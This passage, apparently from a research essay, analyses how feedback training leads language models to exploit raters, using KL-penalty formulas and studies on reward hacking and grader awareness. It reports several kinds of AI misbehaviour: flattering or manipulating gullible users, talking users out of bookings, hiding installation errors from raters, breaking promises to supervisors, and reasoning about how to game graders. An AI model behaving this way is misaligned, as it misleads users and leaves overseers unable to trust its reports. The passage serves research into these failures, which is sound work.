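Even such a small minority can affect what a chatbot learns. Suppose that 2 users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of caution. A chatbot that can't tell them apart does best by being cautious with everyone, which pleases 98. If it can identify the two, it can please all 100 by encouraging only them. The extra reward is tiny, but nothing in the training discourages the harmful replies, because the users who would object never see them.

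Standard tests didn't detect the change. On two measures of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the model that targeted the 2% scored the same as before training. This is expected, because those tests don't include the clues that set off the harmful behaviour.

The obvious remedies also worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data barely reduced the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. But in the booking task, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking once the filter had stopped it from lying about failed bookings. For example, when the system failed while a user was asking about a film festival, the chatbot suggested that reading subtitles all weekend might be tiring.

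This evidence is limited because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They prompted the gullible users to approve of harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people are like this or how reliably they would approve of such replies. The histories also made the gullible users easy to identify. In follow-up tests where half the users were gullible, the chatbot could also learn from subtler clues, though in some tests it had slightly more trouble telling the two groups apart.

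Even so, the result shows a real difference between users and hired raters. A contractor would read the gullible chef's conversation only as an onlooker, and would probably reject the reply.

### Changing only the raters

These cases suggest that models learn to be warm and agreeable when users supply the reward, sometimes at the user's expense. That fits the evidence that people reward agreement more readily in replies to their own messages. The cases also suggest that models learn to make wrong answers look right when the reward imitates someone who can't check the answers, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

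But each study could detect only the kind of fault it looked for. Wen and colleagues counted wrong verdicts on reading and programming questions, where flattery would have brought little reward. OpenAI was responding to complaints about the model's manner. If the same update had also made false statements more convincing, many users wouldn't have noticed, and so wouldn't have complained. The models differed greatly in size and ability, and the tasks, amount of feedback and other rewards differed too. We therefore can't conclude from this comparison that hired raters are safe, or that they are just as bad as users.

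A better test would change only the raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for demographic groups in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to questions related to gender. They then trained a separate model for each group, using equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They repeated the experiment with seven starting models.

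Who gave the ratings affected the results slightly. On measures of emotional awareness or toxicity, models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservative participants' ratings. Models trained on white rather than Black participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better, and those trained on female rather than male participants' ratings scored 3.4 points better. How the researchers combined the ratings seemed to matter more. Training on every rating, including those that disagreed, reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating.

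The differences may have been modest partly because people within each group disagreed so much. When judging toxicity, agreement among raters from the same group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect. The group averages therefore differed much less than the individual raters did.

All of these raters came from Prolific, the site where Hackenburg and colleagues recruited their "public", and none worked under a developer's detailed guidelines. Ali and colleagues also measured tone and toxicity rather than whether anyone had been fooled. Their experiment doesn't show whether guidelines and deadlines change what a model learns, but the same method could be used to test this.

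Some of the necessary data already exists. The dataset that Jha reanalysed has crowdworkers' and experts' verdicts on the same comparisons, so a developer could train a reward model on each group's verdicts, then use each reward model to train a separate copy of the same model. If the people who wrote the prompts also rated the responses, the developer could train a third copy on users' ratings.

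After training, the experimenter would show each model's wrong answers to all three groups, under their usual working conditions, and count how many each group approved. If the mismatch argument is right, a model trained on users' ratings should mislead mainly users, and hired raters should be no more likely to approve its wrong answers than before training.

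## Does a model need to know its raters in advance to exploit them?

A model usually doesn't need to know its raters in advance to exploit them. Feedback training rewards whatever raters favour, so a model can pick up a tactic by happening to use it and scoring well. Prior knowledge matters most for tactics so rare that the model might otherwise never try them. Pretraining may supply some of that knowledge, because much public text describes how people and machines grade AI answers. Recent models do guess what their graders want, but nobody has shown that they learned to do so from such text.

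### Where training is heading

Developers usually reward high scores but subtract a penalty as the model moves away from its starting point. For a given prompt $x$, training then tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model writes it, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model does. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the answer's score, which stands in for the raters' reaction. The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence counts against the average score.

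The model that maximises this has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to".

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the derivation, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a recent short version. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

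$$\beta \ln Z(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Training can't change the first term. The sum in the second term is another KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best the model can do. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

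The public's reaction appears nowhere in the formula. If a tactic persuades voters but leaves raters indifferent, it doesn't change $r$, so feedback training doesn't favor it. The public can matter only through $\pi_0$, the starting model, which learned to write from text that people wrote for one another. Pretraining isn't the only influence on $\pi_0$, since developers usually have the model imitate good examples before feedback training begins.

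### Three tactics and a threat

The formula becomes easier to use if an answer either contains a tactic or doesn't. Suppose that the tactic always changes the score by the same amount, $\Delta$, and that answers with and without it are otherwise alike. Then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the tactic's base rate and $p^*$ is its rate after training. Training multiplies the tactic's odds by a factor that depends only on the raters' reaction and the strength of the penalty.

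The figures below are invented and use $\beta = 0.2$. The third column shows how often raters would choose an answer with the tactic over the same answer without it, and the fourth gives the corresponding reward gap under the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Tactic | Base rate | Raters prefer it | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 5% | 52.5% | 0.1 | 1.65 | 8% |
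| Unsupported detail | 1% | 73% | 1.0 | 148 | 60% |
| Threats | 1% | 27% | −1.0 | 1/148 | 0.007% |
| A very rare trick | 0.0001% | 95% | 3.0 | 3.3 million | 77% |

Flattery starts out five times as common as unsupported detail but ends up much less common, because the raters barely care about it. However, a small preference can still matter. Sharma and colleagues found that the most influential feature in Anthropic's ratings raised an answer's chance of winning to about 56%. A tactic with that effect would rise from 5% to 15% under the same assumptions.

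How often the model produces unsupported detail before training also matters. If the rate began at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would reach 13% after training rather than 60%. For it to still reach 60%, raters would have to prefer unsupported detail 81% of the time rather than 73%. This supports the weak reading of the mismatch argument, that pretraining on the wrong audience makes exploitation milder. But a lower starting rate doesn't prevent exploitation, since 13% is still 130 times the starting rate.

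If a developer strengthened the penalty by setting $\beta$ to 1, unsupported detail would rise only from 1% to 2.7%. But a stronger penalty also limits how much training can increase good habits. If the model checked its arithmetic half the time and raters preferred those answers at the same 73% rate, training would raise the habit to 99% with the weaker penalty but only to 73% with the stronger one.

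A real tactic doesn't always earn the same reward, and its average reward can be a poor guide to how common training will make it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that this depends instead on the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ across the answers that contain the tactic, which gives great weight to the few that score highest. Suppose one flattering answer in 100 scores 2 points more than a plain correction, while the other 99 score 0.1 points less. Flattering answers would then score slightly worse on average. Yet with $\beta$ at 0.2, training would raise the share of flattering answers from 5% to 92%, and nearly all of them would be the high-scoring kind.

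Evidence that raters generally dislike a tactic doesn't rule out the tactic becoming more common during training. This can happen if raters reward even one version of it, provided the model produces that version often enough for training to reinforce it.

### How rare is too rare?

The formula is least trustworthy in the last row of the table, because it gives the best possible end point and assumes that training gets there. A model learns from the answers it writes during training. If it writes 500,000 answers, there is a 61% chance that a one-in-a-million trick appears in none of them, however much raters would have liked it.

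*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of rarity unusually clearly, because the researchers controlled everything their models had seen. They trained small models from scratch on nine million puzzle games, in which a key usually opens a chest. If the key fails several times, the better move is to try a hammer. They then used a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes a group of attempts at each puzzle, and training reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from that group.

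Nine of ten runs with small groups learned the switch to the hammer when it appeared in one of 23 relevant decisions in the training games, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in one of 232 or less often. Reinforcement learning cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because the model kept earning rewards with the key.

But how rare was too rare depended on the amount of training. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned before. The best predictor was how many groups would contain at least one successful use of the hammer. A run had an even chance of learning the switch with about 35 such groups, and a one-in-ten chance with ten.

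The threshold won't be exactly the same for chatbots, since it changed with the model's size and training method even in the puzzles. As a rough illustration, a tactic that always succeeds and appears in 1% of answers would reach 35 successes after 3,500 answers. A tactic that appears in one answer in a million would need 35 million. If the model had learned in pretraining that this rare tactic works on its raters, and so used it in one answer in 1,000, it would need only 35,000. Prior knowledge of the raters could therefore decide whether the model ever learns the rare tactic.

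Rarity is a weaker defence than it appears from these numbers, partly because models generalise. In successful puzzle runs, the model usually learned to switch tools for all nine rules tested, including one for which it had never tried the alternative tool during reinforcement learning. Similarly, a chatbot might learn to invent sources in history answers, where it already does so occasionally, and then start doing it in medical answers.

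A model can also learn something it almost never does if it gets partial credit, with a reward that rises as its attempts get closer. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. When they rewarded models only for producing a complete film quotation about a box of chocolates, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after a slow start, but a smaller one that produced it about 0.5% of the time never did.

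Raters' scores often reward partial progress toward a trick. If raters slightly prefer "research suggests" to a bare claim, and "a 2019 study found" to that, a model can arrive at a fully invented citation through small steps that each raise its score. A model can't learn a trick in this gradual way if it works only when complete, such as a particular phrase that a guideline happens to reward.

Training can also fail to reach the end point for reasons unrelated to raters. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that under a basic reinforcement learning method, answers the starting model produced reasonably often can become so rare during training that learning slows enormously, even with a KL penalty. This could hold back an honest improvement as easily as an exploit.

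More training gives a model more chances to find rare tactics by chance. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that as the company scaled up reinforcement learning, its agents discovered ways to cheat that were more complex and harder to detect. This observation comes from the company's experience rather than a controlled test.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

Some tactics require no theory of human weakness because they work on any rater who lacks information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this mathematically, using the example of an AI that installs software for a user. The rater sees only a log. If an installation fails, an error normally appears in the log, but the AI can send the message somewhere the rater won't look.

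Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points to the user, an openly reported failure costs 4, and a hidden failure costs 5 because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong. If the AI doesn't attempt the installation, the value is 0. Then:

- An AI that always reports errors is worth $(6 - 4)/2 = 1$ on average.
- An AI that always hides them is worth $(6 - 5)/2 = 0.5$.

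But when the installation fails silently, the rater can't tell whether the AI hid an error or never attempted the installation. A rater who considers these equally likely will value the silent log at −2.5 on average. That rater will value the AI that hides errors at $(6 - 2.5)/2 = 1.75$, so training will favour it, and will continue to do so until the rater is at least 80% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

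A model doesn't need to know that its raters are trusting, or anything else about them, to exploit them. It only has to hide an error occasionally during training and receive a better score for it.

Lang and colleagues prove a more general result. Let $J$ be how well a model really does on average, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ how well it does in the estimate of a rater who sees only part of its work. The gap between them is

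$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^{+} - E^{-}$$

where $E^{+}$ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the model's work and $E^{-}$ is the average underestimate. Now compare the model that is really best with the one that looks best to the rater, assuming that neither is best by both standards. Moving from the former to the latter raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the gap must widen. That can happen only if the rater overestimates the work more, underestimates it less, or both.

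Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation "deceptive inflation". Reducing underestimation can be wasteful if the model sacrifices useful work to look good, which they call "overjustification". They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan the next step. Telling raters to trust nothing can cause this problem. In their software example, an overly suspicious rater teaches the AI to produce long logs that the rater would rather not read.

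The proof assumes that a rater forms a consistent estimate of each output's quality from the available information and, apart from some random error, prefers the output with the higher estimate. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues regard the assumption as optimistic. Under this assumption, the problem doesn't depend on the rater being a member of the public. A software engineer or an AI grader who saw the same incomplete log would reward the same hidden errors, just as the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment rewarded false claims about bookings.

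In this theory, the protection comes from what the rater knows about the model. A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how often the model hid its errors would correctly value, on average, a log that showed no errors, and the gap would disappear. No real rater knows this, especially while training keeps changing the model. A more practical remedy is to show raters the full log, or have a few of them inspect it at greater cost.

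### Are the raters in the training data?

Premise 1 of the mismatch argument must mean that pretraining teaches models mainly about the public, though public text also describes AI raters in some detail. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper includes the company's instructions to labellers. Google publishes long guidelines for the people who rate its search results. Journalists and workers have described conditions at suppliers such as GlobalLogic, and outside researchers have analysed HealthBench's rubrics.

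A model that had learned this material could know how little time some raters have and what rubrics tend to reward. That knowledge would be more useful for getting high ratings than anything in a campaign speech.

Developers rarely publish a list of their training documents, so it is hard to tell whether a particular model has absorbed public writing about raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a mixture of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. The company's web crawler does not enter pages that require a password or sign-in, so it would miss guidelines on a supplier's private website unless someone had copied them to an open page. The system card is itself a public document about raters, since it discloses that crowd workers help improve the models by selecting preferred answers.

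The presence of a document in the pretraining data also doesn't prove that it affects a model's behaviour. The cleanest test would be to pretrain one model with the documents about raters and another without them, but that would be very expensive. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took the cheaper approach of training existing models further on invented documents about graders, using the same next-word prediction as in pretraining.

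A language model wrote thousands of these documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, the automated grader used in OpenAI's training rewarded finishing a task, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described the preferences but not how AI models responded to them, so a model couldn't simply imitate their characters. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

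They tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from its reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, before any safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became much more sensitive to such text as reinforcement learning went on. Text about a grader can therefore change what a model does, even if the model never receives a reward for the change.

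The late snapshot was already breaking its promises about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to be dishonest. The large change came from the documents about a grader that valued honesty.

The experiment also gave the models a better chance to learn about their grader than ordinary pretraining would. They saw about 20 million tokens on a single subject at the end of their training, whereas real documents about raters are scattered through a far larger collection. Højmark and colleagues also adjusted the training to make the new information more prominent, and even then the models often failed to recall it in some tasks. Their invented grader was also an automatic code checker, not a contractor choosing between two answers.

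Still, the result makes the strong form of premise 1 hard to defend. Information about graders can influence a model that has learned to optimize for its score, and pretraining data includes information about more than just the public.

### What do models guess about their graders?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can partly see whether they think about grading. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI reported that such thoughts became more common during o3's reinforcement learning, and that more recent models showed the same trend. o3 considered a wider range of theories about what earned a reward and sometimes searched its computer environment for a grading program. In one test about falsifying records, its reasoning included the possibility that "the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability".

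That is a guess about the kind of AI grader this training might well have used. But it doesn't show whether the idea came from articles about AI grading, experience during training, or both. The increase during reinforcement learning suggests that experience matters, at least in making the model use its knowledge.

Anthropic found similar guesses in early versions of Claude Opus 4.8, even in tasks that never mentioned a grader. In one, the model had to add a post to a business's social media schedule. It noticed an ambiguity about a hashtag and reasoned that a grader would probably check that the post included a discount code and a web address and had no hashtags. In another, a user asked it to schedule something for a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, and did not ask what the user meant.

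A biology test of a version of the model without the usual safeguards produced a more worrying example. The task had two conflicting requirements, and the model favoured the one that a grader could verify more easily. This strategy would work against a hurried rater, and it requires only a sense of what the rater can check, not knowledge of the rater's tastes.

Guesses about a grader are harder to find when the model doesn't write them down. Anthropic looked for them with an experimental tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, it found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned one. It classed the model's awareness of a grader as exploitative in 0.5% of all sampled episodes. Anthropic doesn't trust the tool to give precise rates, and it saw no clear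 cases of written guesses in the finished model.

There is some evidence that these internal representations help a model score well. According to Højmark and colleagues, when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. That could mean the model had been exploiting flaws in the grading, but a clear idea of what the grader requires could also help a model score well without exploiting any flaws.

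Thinking about graders doesn't always lead to exploiting them. In OpenAI's study, successful reward hacking stayed very rare during the part of training it examined. But in many alignment tests, the model's rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed high. In one test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a copy of its survey answers, the rate was high throughout but ended close to where it started, even though the model thought about oversight more and more. Such thoughts were rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed them in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding assistant and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

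Nearly all of these reports concern automatic graders, mostly in coding and computer tasks. None includes a model reasoning about how to win over a human rater, such as a contractor or a cardiologist. Models may do that less, or researchers may have looked for it less. A chatbot can also learn a confident tone without reasoning about its raters, since the formula for $\pi^*$ requires only that confident answers score higher.

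### When the raters keep changing

The sceptic's best reply is that raters and their instructions change. Developers revise guidelines mid-project, switch suppliers, and replace people with AI graders, so a document about raters may be out of date before a model learns from it. A current model couldn't learn from OpenAI's published 2022 instructions how today's raters weigh helpfulness against truth.

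Models sometimes guess wrong about what their raters reward. OpenAI warns that a model may recognise a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, yet conclude that graders reward obedience. A model that acts confidently on outdated beliefs about its raters could score worse than one with no beliefs about them.

Changes in raters' preferences also limit what a model can learn from feedback training. Suppose half the ratings come from people who prefer bulleted lists 73% of the time, and the other half come from people whose new guidelines make them prefer plain paragraphs just as often. Overall, lists win half the time. A reward model that can't tell the groups apart will learn to score the two formats equally, and training won't change how often the model uses lists.

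Rotating raters works only when their preferences differ. If two groups follow different guidelines but both have 15 minutes and can't check an invented citation, the citation will keep winning with both. Rotation doesn't remove the weaknesses raters share, which are also the ones a model is most likely to find by trial and error. To remove those, a developer has to change what raters can see or check, for example by giving them the full log, the source passage or another half an hour.
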